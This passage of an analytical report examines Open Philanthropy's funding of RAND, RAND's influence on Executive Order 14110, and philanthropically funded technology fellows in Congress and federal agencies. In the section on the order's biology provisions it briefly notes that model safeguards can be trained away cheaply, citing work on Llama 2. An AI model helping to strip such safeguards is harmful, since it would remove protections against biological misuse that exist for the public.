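In his written testimony for a Senate subcommittee hearing on 19 September 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) said that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics". He warned that without safeguards, better models would keep lowering the barriers until one person could kill millions. He did not mention Open Philanthropy, although it had recently given his employer $10 million for biosecurity.

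Alstott was more careful when the subcommittee's chair, Senator Maggie Hassan, asked him about the risk. He replied that RAND was still working out how large it was, according to the transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). He said that an experiment comparing teams with and without AI was under way and that he could not comment on the intermediate results. That experiment later found no significant difference between the teams. Alstott's written claim was not exactly false, because a search engine would also count as "assisting", but senators could easily have taken it to mean that RAND had measured a danger when it had not.

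Dewey Murdick, who ran CSET, disagreed with him at the same hearing. CSET got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, which also funded RAND. Murdick said that chatbots might matter less than people feared because the information barrier was "already extremely low", and that other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably deserved higher priority. If Open Philanthropy's money determined what its grantees told Congress, Murdick should have been the more alarming witness, since CSET depended on it far more than RAND did.

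Alstott argued that information had been the last barrier. He said that someone who knows how to build a nuclear weapon still has to obtain fissile material, but human cells are themselves factories for a pandemic. A few weeks later, 1a3orn used the same comparison to question whether a lack of information was what stopped people.

Politico presented Senator Mitt Romney's response to the hearing as a sign that Alstott's message had influenced him. Romney said the testimony had underscored "the fright that exists in my soul". But before any witness spoke, he had already said that he was more terrified by AI than hopeful about it, and had raised the ideas of tracking chips and having experts test models before release. He also admitted that he understood only about half of what the witnesses recommended, and thought Congress had no chance of turning it into a bill. The White House ended up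 acting before Congress did.

### How much of the order RAND wrote

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), covered a wide range of subjects, including hiring and consumer protection. The dispute about RAND concerns section 4, on the safety and security of AI.

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4 of the order. Cruz repeated this account in his letter to Matheny, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), and noted that a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) went further, claiming that RAND drafted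 the final documents, but gave no evidence.

Before Biden signed the order, Matheny told RAND staff at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Cruz seems to have had this remark in mind when he wrote that Matheny "openly admitted" RAND's help with the drafting. But the meeting was internal, and informing an order can mean much less than helping to draft it.

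In 2025 a RAND spokesperson gave Fox News a fuller answer, quoted in *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI*. The spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that RAND researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it.

These accounts leave little doubt that RAND contributed, but they differ on how much of the text came from its staff. The drafts and emails between RAND and the White House would settle that question. It is quite believable that officials approached RAND first. Matheny and Alstott had both recently worked on technology and security in the same White House. At the September hearing, a third witness, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told senators that the government was badly short of people who understood AI or biosecurity.

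### The order beside Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz wrote that the order captured all six recommendations in Alstott's testimony. The order covers most of the same subjects, but its rules are much weaker than what Alstott recommended.

| Alstott, September 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Owners report very large clusters; the Commerce Department proposes a rule on foreign customers of cloud companies |
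| Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must protect them from theft | Developers above the same threshold report how they protect their models |
| Independent assessors check these models before and during training and before release, and the government can hold back unsafe ones | Developers report the results of their own safety tests |
| A safe harbour lets companies and government share safety problems | No general safe harbour |
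| Sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it check who their customers are | Officials write a screening framework for sellers |
| Sellers screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for danger | Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy from sellers that follow the framework |

The shared threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or a hundred trillion trillion steps of arithmetic. Alstott described it as several times more than anyone had used to train a model. Together with Politico's report, the match is fairly good evidence that RAND's advice reached the order's text, though two groups could have settled on the same round number because people in the field were already discussing it.

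The order left out Alstott's most controversial idea. He had suggested holding back unsafe models, and his April proposal would have required licences. Under the order, a developer had to tell the government about a powerful model but could then release it, whatever the tests had shown. If Open Philanthropy had been funding an effort to secure licensing, that effort failed, because the order did not include it.

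Biology was prominent in the order. Its reporting rules applied to "dual-use foundation models", and a model could qualify by making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use biological weapons. Safeguards did not exempt a model. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security explained in its annotated version of the order (CNAS, 2023) that people can train safeguards away for a few hundred dollars, as Gopal and colleagues had also found with Llama 2. The reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousand times lower than for other models. Alstott had not proposed this lower threshold in his testimony.

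The order also commissioned two studies of how AI could increase or reduce biological risks, according to CSET's guide to these provisions. The Department of Homeland Security was to consult experts and advise the president, and the National Academies were to study the biosecurity risks. The Academies published their study in 2025, and its findings were reassuring. People who wanted only to confirm the funder's fears would have had little reason to request that study.

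Both CSET and CNAS had received grants from Open Philanthropy. A congressional aide could therefore have read both think tanks' guides to the order without hearing from anyone outside the same funder's network. The guides were not necessarily biased, but they were less independent of each other than they seemed.

### Why the match says little about the money

Open Philanthropy said the first gift would pay partly for research to guide policymakers towards "wise decisions about emerging technology and security priorities", a goal that almost any AI policy would fit. Open Philanthropy's broader concern with catastrophes from AI and engineered pandemics is much closer to section 4 of the order. The funder, RAND's leaders and the order's drafters therefore agreed on much.

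The funding could have influenced RAND's views, or Open Philanthropy could have chosen to fund people who already agreed with it, so it matters what RAND's leaders thought earlier. In testimony in March 2023, before any of the gifts in the table, Matheny asked for an AI regulatory framework, hardware tracking and more biodefence. Open Philanthropy said it backed RAND because it was impressed with Matheny's past work on technology and security, which is close to describing a selection effect.

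Matheny had ties to Open Philanthropy before he joined RAND, as the founding director of CSET, which opened in 2019 with the funder's money. He therefore already had some reason to please the funder when he testified in March, before the gifts to RAND. In 2017, he told an effective altruism forum that people in the movement should take government jobs and that even "fairly junior positions" could have great influence. He also recommended working for government contractors and think tanks. The talk shows that he already belonged to the movement and wanted it to influence government, but the quoted parts do not include his views on regulating AI.

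There is less evidence about Alstott. He had managed research on AI and biosecurity at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, so he did not take up these subjects for the money. But his licensing proposal dates from the same month as the first gift. He had probably been working on it for longer, since by 19 April it was detailed and about 40 people on Capitol Hill had it. Negotiating a $5.5 million gift also takes time, so the dates do not show whether the gift influenced the proposal.

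Matheny's position became more specific after the gift. In March he wanted the government to consider a framework, and by October he had recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*. This change could be evidence of influence, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 in the meantime, and other people were reaching the same conclusion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, put licensing into a legislative framework. The best comparison would be with security experts who had no money from Open Philanthropy and no AI company to protect. If they moved towards licensing just as quickly, the gifts explain little of the change in Matheny's position.

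The money very likely helped RAND act on its leaders' views. RAND used Open Philanthropy's April gift to launch two new initiatives, so it could train and employ more people on subjects that both Matheny and the funder considered urgent. Policymakers then heard more from one side of an argument, even if nobody at RAND had changed their mind. There is much better evidence for this than for the more serious charge that the money bought an executive order.

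### Matheny's seat at Anthropic

In September 2023 Matheny became one of the five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. At about the same time, RAND was advising on rules for companies like Anthropic. Hiday said RAND had reviewed the position for potential conflicts of interest and described Matheny as a "financially disinterested trustee".

That reply addresses whether Matheny would profit from the rules. But a trustee also has duties to the organisation, which can affect judgement even without payment. By the medical definition, Matheny had a conflict of interest while he was both a trustee and the head of a think tank advising on AI rules. RAND said he had no role in crafting the order. If true, that would make the conflict much less serious, but outsiders cannot check it.

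Some evidence suggests that he was not promoting Anthropic's interests. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, said publicly in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Matheny and Alstott were recommending it that year. Licensing might still have helped Anthropic by keeping out smaller rivals, as critics argued, but it would be odd for someone acting on the company's behalf to recommend a policy that one of its founders publicly opposed.

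### The House Science Committee and the safety institute

The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to set up an AI Safety Institute. On 2 November 2023, three days after Biden signed the order, NIST staff told aides to the House Science Committee that they intended to fund AI safety research at two outside groups. They mentioned no competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

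Six members of the committee wrote to NIST on 14 December to object. They included the Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. The members complained that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and fail to provide evidence for their claims. They wanted NIST to hold anyone it funded to the usual scientific standards.

The letter did not name the two groups. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* cites an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large technology company, both anonymous, who said RAND was one of them. The policy professional also objected to RAND receiving government money while it was taking money from Open Philanthropy. The policy professional's employer may well have had its own reasons to resist AI safety rules. But the letter does support part of the story, since a footnote lists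 a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as a worrying example of work without academic peer review. RAND did not respond to questions about the partnership. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

If the two sources were right, RAND stood to receive federal money through an institute created by an order it had helped to draft. That would be an ordinary financial conflict of interest, even if Open Philanthropy had never funded RAND. The committee proposed open competition and better evidence, which would also have addressed much of the concern about Open Philanthropy's funding. The following month, RAND published its controlled experiment, which met the demand for evidence better than most work in the field.

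### Cruz's letter

Cruz's letter of 13 September 2024 was much more partisan. Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Biden administration of using AI rules to censor Americans, and he connected this to RAND's earlier research on misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security. He gave Matheny two weeks to explain RAND's role in the order and identify the staff who had worked on it. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024), he also asked for a list of meetings.

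RAND had contracts to study misinformation, and section 4 included work on labelling AI-generated content. But the reporting rules that most alarmed Cruz applied to models because they might help with weapons or cyberattacks, or escape human control, not because they might spread misinformation.

Open Philanthropy got its money mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna and had itself made a grant to OpenAI, so Cruz was wrong to call it "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Its main donor was, however, an early investor in Anthropic, which is a good reason for scrutiny.

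In September 2024, Cruz also told Matheny "you are one of five members" of Anthropic's trust, citing the company's announcement from a year earlier. Matheny appears to have left the trust in December 2023. He was a trustee when Biden signed the order, so the conflict was still relevant to what RAND did in 2023, but Cruz presented it as current.

Cruz also cited Tasha McCauley, a part-time RAND scientist who had been on OpenAI's board. She left the board after joining the vote to dismiss Altman, so she is a poor example of someone looking after the company's interests. The Horizon Institute was a stronger example, because it placed fellows at RAND and had Matheny on its board, although the Washington Examiner describes this as an advisory board.

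Cruz's larger charge was that the order protected powerful, established AI companies. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, had argued in 2023 that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and leave smaller ones alone. Many experts disagreed about licensing rules. Deborah Raji of Berkeley, for instance, thought only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime. Levine had the better argument about the order Biden signed, because its general reporting threshold was above every existing model and a start-up training a much smaller model had nothing to report.

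### After the order

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Open Philanthropy continued to support RAND after that, with the May 2025 gift listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2025). The undated $6 million gift appears to have gone to the centre that Alstott directed, judging by the title Cruz's letter gives him. Open Philanthropy does not connect that gift with the order. A critic might see the gift as a reward for Alstott's work on AI policy, while Open Philanthropy would probably say that it was still backing people whose work it valued.

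RAND adapted to the new administration. Its spokesperson said in 2025 that much of its analysis now dealt with parts of Trump's AI Action Plan, including biosecurity and AI model testing. The spokesperson also said Matheny understood that the administration might see AI policy differently. When the Washington Examiner wrote again about Biden's AI advisers in April 2026, Cruz's office did not respond to its request for comment.

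By then the administration was changing its position. In May 2026 Fortune (2026) reported a renewed push to test advanced models on national security grounds after the uproar over Anthropic's Mythos model. The following month Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, although its government oversight of models is voluntary and developers need no licence or advance approval.

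Open Philanthropy's network had no obvious influence over the Trump administration, whose adviser David Sacks was attacking groups linked to effective altruism. Officials can evidently come to favour government testing of powerful models without sympathising with the foundation or its grantees. The comparison is imperfect, because RAND and other grantees were still offering Washington advice, but it makes the resemblance between RAND's proposals and Biden's order even weaker evidence that anyone had bought the order.

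## Fellows in Congress and federal agencies paid with philanthropic money

Besides funding RAND researchers who advised the government from outside, Open Philanthropy paid for technology fellows to work in Senate offices, House committees and federal agencies. Critics say that a donor who pays a senator's staff can influence a bill before the public has seen it. Defenders say that Congress badly needs people who understand AI and biology, and that the fellows answer only to the offices they join. Most of this argument is about AI fellows, and there is much less evidence about biosecurity fellows.

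### From application to placement

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which now runs the programme, chooses the fellows. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the selection and training of the cohort that starts work in 2027. Applicants answer written questions, give references, attend interviews and do a short paid work test. Successful applicants train part-time from January to March, mostly online, learning how the federal government works and how to write policy memos.

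In April and May the fellows approach the offices they would like to join. Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews, but each office decides whom to accept. Horizon then pays a base salary of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks, and their placements last six months. Placements for the others last a year, and all placements can be renewed once. The host organisation directs and supervises all the work.

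A donor therefore has little control over what a fellow does on a given day. It could have much more influence over who enters the pool and what they learn before they meet an employer, because Horizon decides both. That influence can also outlast the fellowship, since over 90% of Horizon's former fellows went on to full-time jobs in policy and government.

### How Open Philanthropy's fellowship became Horizon

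Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, got the idea for a fellowship while recruiting for CSET, the Georgetown think tank. He met people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, and found them risky to hire. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said there were few programmes he could send them to. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to try out the fellowship while he set up a separate nonprofit.

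Open Philanthropy took applications until September 2021 and sought people with an interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI, biosecurity and related technologies. In January 2022 it recommended $2,869,940 for the first cohort of 15 fellows, or about $191,000 per fellow, including the cost of running the programme. It published the fellows' names, subjects and hosts.

| Placement in 2022 | AI fellows | Biosecurity fellows |
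|---|---|---|
| Congress | 2 | 0 |
| Federal agencies | 1 | 2 |
| Think tanks | 7 | 3 |

Of the first biosecurity fellows, one worked at the Pentagon, one at the Department of Health and Human Services, and three at think tanks. None went to Congress. The three at think tanks joined the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so their fellowships mainly added staff to organisations that the funder, Open Philanthropy, already supported with large grants.

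Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that Horizon's founders began the fellowship as consultants and that the foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement". Zwetsloot also says he ran it independently. The original call for applicants suggests a somewhat closer relationship. It said that outside advisers would "help us review" applications, which could be consistent with both men's accounts if the consultants made the decisions in the foundation's name. But it also said that renewing a fellowship would require Open Philanthropy's agreement as well as the host's.

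Horizon is now a separate organisation with other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. Its policy is to refuse money from anyone who wants to use the fellowship to achieve specific policy outcomes. This policy would not exclude a foundation that has a strong interest in a subject but no particular bill in mind. When Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer. The Washington Examiner later reported that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so the gift could have paid for more than four years at that rate.

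### What Congress's rules allow

House members generally cannot accept private money or free labour for their official work. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly serve the fellow's education and give special interests no undue advantage. An office should not assign a fellow any duties that bring a "direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor. In one of the manual's examples, a drug company keeps paying a scientist while she spends a year with the Science Committee. The committee may accept her if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

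Under Senate Ethics Committee guidance (2021), the supervising senator judges whether a fellowship is mainly educational. Senate Rule 41 (*United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*) requires a fellow who works full-time for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The supervisor must report who is paying the fellow, and how much, at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end.

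Offices have often ignored these requirements. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, checked Senate records against a list of fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* reports that only 30% of the 230 Senate placements on the list from 2008 to 2018 had both required forms. The House required no public report. These figures are evidence of weak enforcement in general, but they predate Horizon and don't cover its fellows.

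Even a properly completed Senate form may not identify the original donor. The form must name the organisation paying the fellow, but that organisation does not have to say where it got the money, so a form could name Horizon without mentioning Open Philanthropy.

It is also unclear what counts as a benefit to a foundation. A drug company benefits when Congress extends its patents, but Open Philanthropy has no products to sell. If only profit counts, a foundation can pay for staff to work on exactly the policies it wants, but if progress on a cause also counts, a fellow whose salary comes from a cancer charity could not work on cancer research. The Senate rule that POGO quotes bars work related to the interests of the "company or industry" that provides the money, a phrase that describes a foundation poorly.

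### The Senate offices leading on AI

In October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A Horizon fellow worked for each of the three senators on whom Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, mainly relied for AI legislation: Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

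Heinrich's and Rounds's fellows worked on AI, and photographs show both fellows at a closed Senate forum with technology executives that September. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, had an AI fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. The House Science Committee also had an AI fellow, and the Senate Commerce Committee had given its former AI fellow a permanent job.

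Young's fellow was the only biosecurity fellow in Congress whom Politico identified. Young's spokesperson said the fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and was concentrating on the senator's role on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The statement that all three senators had fellows "working on AI or biosecurity" could easily suggest a larger biosecurity presence than the one fellow Politico identified.

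Tim Stretton, who directs work on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), told Politico that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", and called this a conflict of interest. He said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain.

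Horizon paid the fellows largely with money from a couple's foundation, so calling them the industry's staffers goes too far. But Moskovitz, one of the two donors, had invested in Anthropic, so a fellow working on AI licensing could conceivably affect the value of his investment. A biosecurity fellow working on hospital stockpiles or orders for synthetic DNA would have no obvious effect on Anthropic's profits. Stretton's financial objection is therefore much stronger for AI fellows. His broader objection, that a funder should not pay staff to work on its own priorities, applies equally to both groups.

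POGO had two fellows of its own on House committees when it published its study of the forms. They had to agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and POGO limited its contact with them to employment matters such as pay. Horizon stays in touch with its fellows to offer professional support and career advice, and Open Philanthropy's original plan called for them to meet regularly with one another and with senior policy figures. Such meetings are useful to someone new to Washington, but they also keep fellows in a network that shares many of the funder's concerns, which POGO's stricter limit on contact would help prevent.

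David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more worried about disclosure. He said using Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism and AI companies. He asked people to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobbying group, paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a seemingly independent foundation.

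The charge of concealment is hard to support for the first cohort, because Open Philanthropy had published the fellows' names and hosts on its website. Skaggs had a better case about what came later. Levine would not say how much the foundation had spent on fellows since the first grant, saying the figure was still changing, and Zwetsloot would not give the foundation's share of Horizon's funding. A fellow's Senate colleague, or a lobbyist meeting the fellow, would have had to do some research to learn who was ultimately paying.

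### What Horizon and the senators replied

Zwetsloot said that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices, and that the fellows disagreed about the dangers of AI. He and Levine said neither organisation screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks. Levine added that Open Philanthropy also funded AI policy groups that did not share its concerns about catastrophe.

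Politico found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, that complicates this reply. It said that people who shared the foundation's "interests in global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology could be considered for the fellowship. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". By October 2023 this language no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

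Both statements can be sincere, since someone can be interested in catastrophic risks and think that people exaggerate them. But a biologist who considers engineered pandemics a distraction from ordinary disease is less likely to apply to a programme that advertises for people with the funder's interests. The first call for applications also asked for a statement of motivation. This is a likely way for a selection effect to arise, even if no one ever rejected an applicant over their opinions.

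The fellows' backgrounds and views varied, however. One of the AI fellows in 2022 had studied algorithmic fairness and joined a project on equity in public technology, the kind of present-day problem that critics accused the network of neglecting. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows doubted effective altruists' ideas, and a few had published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI. The newspaper counted nine fellows whom Horizon had placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

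A spokesperson for Senator Blumenthal said the senator made "his own, independent decisions on policy", but would not say whether the fellow was helping with his licensing plan. Senator Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides. Senator Rounds's office did not respond to Politico. The House Science Committee said its fellow worked to advance the committee's own priorities.

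These replies answer the claim that a foundation was giving orders to Senate staff, for which there is no evidence. They do much less to answer Stretton, because a senator may make every final decision and still depend on a fellow to say which options exist and which experts to call. Blumenthal's office could have removed some of the suspicion by saying what its fellow did.

### Fellowships with money from technology companies

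Levine and Zwetsloot both pointed out that other organisations send technology fellows to Congress. The comparison helps Horizon in one respect, because AI companies have paid for some of these fellows more directly. In *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, Bordelon (2023) described six AI fellows whom AAAS placed in Senate offices in autumn 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the programme's money.

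The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. He suggested it to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July 2023, then asked friends at the companies to contribute. Two of the fellows joined the offices of Heinrich and Rounds, which already had fellows from Horizon. AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing the fellows or their offices. Its usual fellowship programme, which placed more than 270 people that year, gets most of its money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits.

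Stretton also objected to the AAAS cohort, comparing it to large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. The cohort's funding is a clearer conflict than Horizon's under the House manual's drug company example. An AI company has a direct commercial interest in AI rules, whereas Moskovitz's interest came through an investment whose proceeds he had promised to charity. Neither the cohort nor the companies' money had any reported connection to biosecurity.

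TechCongress, which has sent technologists to Congress since 2016, has tried to avoid the problem. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman provided its first money, but by 2023 it was refusing corporate donations and relying on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford Foundations. Its founder, Travis Moore, a former congressional aide, said he was wary of applicants who wanted to work on only one technology. TechCongress sends equal numbers of fellows to Democratic and Republican offices.

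TechCongress's general recruitment policy makes it harder for a donor to use the programme to promote one issue. Horizon recruits specialists in the subjects that Open Philanthropy cares about most, so its donors can better predict what its fellows will work on. The programmes are financially connected, though. Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 to help start the AI cohort, and Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page in a grants database, lists $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress. An office that wanted an AI specialist whose fellowship had no money from Horizon or the technology industry would have had few programmes to choose from.

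Congress could avoid much of this by paying for its own experts. In the 1990s, it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which gave lawmakers technical advice. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* puts the office's final annual budget at $22 million, or $45 million in today's money, and cites an estimate that a replacement would cost closer to $100 million. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, broadly welcomes privately funded fellowships but asks why Congress does not hire the people itself. Zwetsloot has said he hopes such fellowships will become unnecessary.

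Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found no House member who directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first by recruiting a fellow for his own staff.

### Staff on loan to the White House

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities, nonprofits and some other organisations lend employees to federal agencies. Politico said the Act also covers fellows in Congress, but the House and Senate have their own rules for them.

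Older federal guidance, *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, requires a person to work for the lending organisation for at least 90 days before being lent to an agency, and applies federal conflict-of-interest laws during the loan. Horizon starts paying fellows when their placements begin, so some of its agency placements may use another legal arrangement or a partner that already employs the fellow. The agency and the lender negotiate who pays. The agency can cover all, some or none of the cost, according to a toolkit from OES, an evaluation office in the General Services Administration.

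In April 2026, the Washington Examiner reported, from documents it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, that Jason Matheny had used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring Ben Buchanan into the Biden White House to work on AI policy. Matheny, the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. Buchanan was a Georgetown professor who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, made up of $55 million when it opened and $42 million in 2021. CSET says it has complete discretion over its research and recommendations.

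Buchanan helped design restrictions on exporting advanced computer chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the restrictions. The newspaper noted that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the government, and that some people considered the arrangement a conflict of interest.

The case concerns chip exports, not biology, and is a poor example of a donor paying a government salary. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. He still had ties to Georgetown, which had received a great deal of money from Open Philanthropy, and to a former boss who had hired him again. Those ties deserved disclosure, but they were weaker than a salary from the funder would have been.

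Anthropic's support for the chip rules is weak evidence of why Buchanan favoured them. The company wrote its letter years after he entered the White House, and many national security experts wanted the same restrictions to slow China's military use of AI. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had strictly followed the law and the ethics rules, and that his only bosses were Biden and senior White House officials. He added that Trump had also used the Act to hire AI experts.

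### Cruz's letters to the agencies

Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department about such staff loans on 1 July 2024, two months before he wrote to RAND. President Biden's executive order on AI had given agencies more than 100 tasks. By April 2024 they had met their deadlines, though they had hired only about 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suspected that they had used borrowed staff to do the rest of the work.

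The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* presents the letters as an inquiry into technology companies. Cruz asserted that "large AI technology companies are influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". His main evidence about Moskovitz was a *New York Post* article that said he was paying fellows in AI roles at the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. The article described payments by an individual with money in an AI company, not by a technology company. Cruz also named two officials who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but a past job is a different kind of tie from a salary that an outside organisation is still paying.

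Cruz's complaint about secrecy had better support. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2022 that the government's personnel office did not know how often agencies used the lending programme, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published Cruz's letter to the National Science Foundation, which had asked for money to help support 1,630 such positions without saying which organisations the people would come from. Most were presumably scientists from ordinary universities, but Congress could not tell whether they were.

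Cruz asked the agency to list each borrowed person's job, office and AI work, and to provide a copy of the written agreement required for the loan. Those are sensible questions for any administration. Complete answers would show how many people came from groups with Open Philanthropy money, whether any of them worked on biological risks, and how many people came from companies or other foundations. Readers could then judge how large Moskovitz's share was.

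### Whether a fellow has influenced a biosecurity rule

None of these investigations traced a biosecurity provision in a law, regulation or executive order to a Horizon fellow. Politico's reporting on legislation was about AI licensing, the Washington Examiner's was about chips, and Cruz named no biosecurity rule. RAND's advice on the 2023 executive order has a much better documented link to biological risk policy than any known action by a fellow.

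In the closest known case, Horizon placed a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. According to Horizon's profile, the fellow researched export controls and "their ability to mitigate converged AI and bio risks". This is the subject in dispute, and the research could have influenced officials, but the Washington Examiner, which found the profile, did not connect the research to any rule.

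Young's biosecurity fellow was better placed to affect legislation, because Young served on the biotechnology commission, which was preparing recommendations for Congress. The commission issued its reassuring statement about chatbots in January 2024, a few months after Politico's article. Nobody has shown that the fellow worked on this statement. If the fellow influenced it, the result was the opposite of what critics of Open Philanthropy would expect.

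One fellow at the Department of Health and Human Services helped run the programme that sent Americans free COVID-19 tests and masks. This is ordinary public health work, and Filippa Lentzos would have had little reason to object to it.

Tracing a fellow's work on a bill is difficult but possible. POGO linked a fellow paid by the American Nuclear Society to a 2016 energy bill because Senator Lisa Murkowski had thanked him by name and he had written on the society's blog about working on it. He had reported receiving $60,000 from the society, which had endorsed the bill. POGO still could not tell which sections he had worked on. Horizon's biosecurity fellows have left no comparable public record.

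Legislative staff usually work anonymously, so the lack of a record of the fellows' influence is only weak evidence that they had none. A fellow can change a bill by recommending a witness or talking a senator out of an idea, and neither would appear in the bill's text. The evidence shows that Open Philanthropy paid to put people who shared its interests where they could affect policy, but not that they changed any biosecurity policy.

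## Investments and family ties linking the funder to AI companies

Critics of Horizon's fellows often pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. If the foundation's donor and staff gained whenever Anthropic or OpenAI did, the fellows, think tanks and researchers it paid were taking money from an interested party. Several of these ties were close when Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described them in October 2023, but most have changed since then.

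| Tie | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI | 2017 | The foundation received no shares for it |
| Moskovitz's part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic | 2021 | He moved the shares to his charity in 2025 |
| Luke Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board | He held it in October 2023 | He has left the board |
| Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei | They were married by October 2023 | He now works at Anthropic |

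### People with a foot in both places

The tie to OpenAI is the weakest. Sam Altman, its chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, the year before the grant, and in 2023 Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI. But Levine said the grant was for work on AI safety and was "not an equity investment", so it gave the foundation no stake that would rise in value with OpenAI.

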